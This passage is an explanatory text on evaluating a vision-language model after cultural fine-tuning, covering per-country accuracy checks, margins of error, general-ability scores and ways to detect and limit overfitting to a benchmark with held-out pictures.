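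If the new version's wrong answers include many Georgian dishes labelled "Azerbaijan", then Azerbaijan has partly replaced the old fallback country, and its over-prediction will have risen along with its accuracy. The developer should then add Georgian pictures or reduce the share of Azerbaijani ones.

Small losses are harder to rule out than large ones. Suppose the new version corrects 5% of the answers for a country but gets another 5% wrong that were right before, so the score doesn't change. With 100 pictures, the margin of error on the change is about 6 points either way, so a real loss of 5 points could go unnoticed. With 400 pictures, the margin is about 3 points. If 400 per country is too many, the developer can pool the pictures from several countries that should be unaffected, but gains in some countries may then offset a loss in another.

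General ability fell only slightly after the CultureVLM training. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score dropped from 70.1% to 69.3% on a test of school science and from 58.3% to 57.9% on a test of reading text in pictures. Such tests won't reveal that a model has begun to confuse Georgian and Azerbaijani food, so they can't replace the country-by-country check.

To see whether a developer has tuned a model to the test, suppose accuracy on Azerbaijan rose by 20 points on the old test but by 6 on new pictures of equal difficulty. About 14 points of the apparent improvement then came from familiarity with the old test. The tester can look for the source by changing one thing at a time:

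- If the gain disappears in open-ended questions, the model may have become better only at choosing from options.
- If accuracy rises even with the pictures removed, the options or wording give the answer away.
- If the gain holds only for items in the training set, the model has learned those items and not much about the rest of the country's food or clothing.
- If a model trained to ignore backgrounds improves only on the scenes used in training, it has learned those scenes.

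The new pictures will also become less useful as a test, because once a developer has seen the results and adjusted the model, the next version may improve on them without improving anywhere else. Dadas and colleagues keep most of their tasks private to limit leaks into training data. A tester can likewise have someone outside the development team hold the pictures, run both versions and return only the results for each country. Even then, the developer learns a little about the test from each round of adjustments, so it is best to keep a final set of pictures that nobody uses until the developer has finished.
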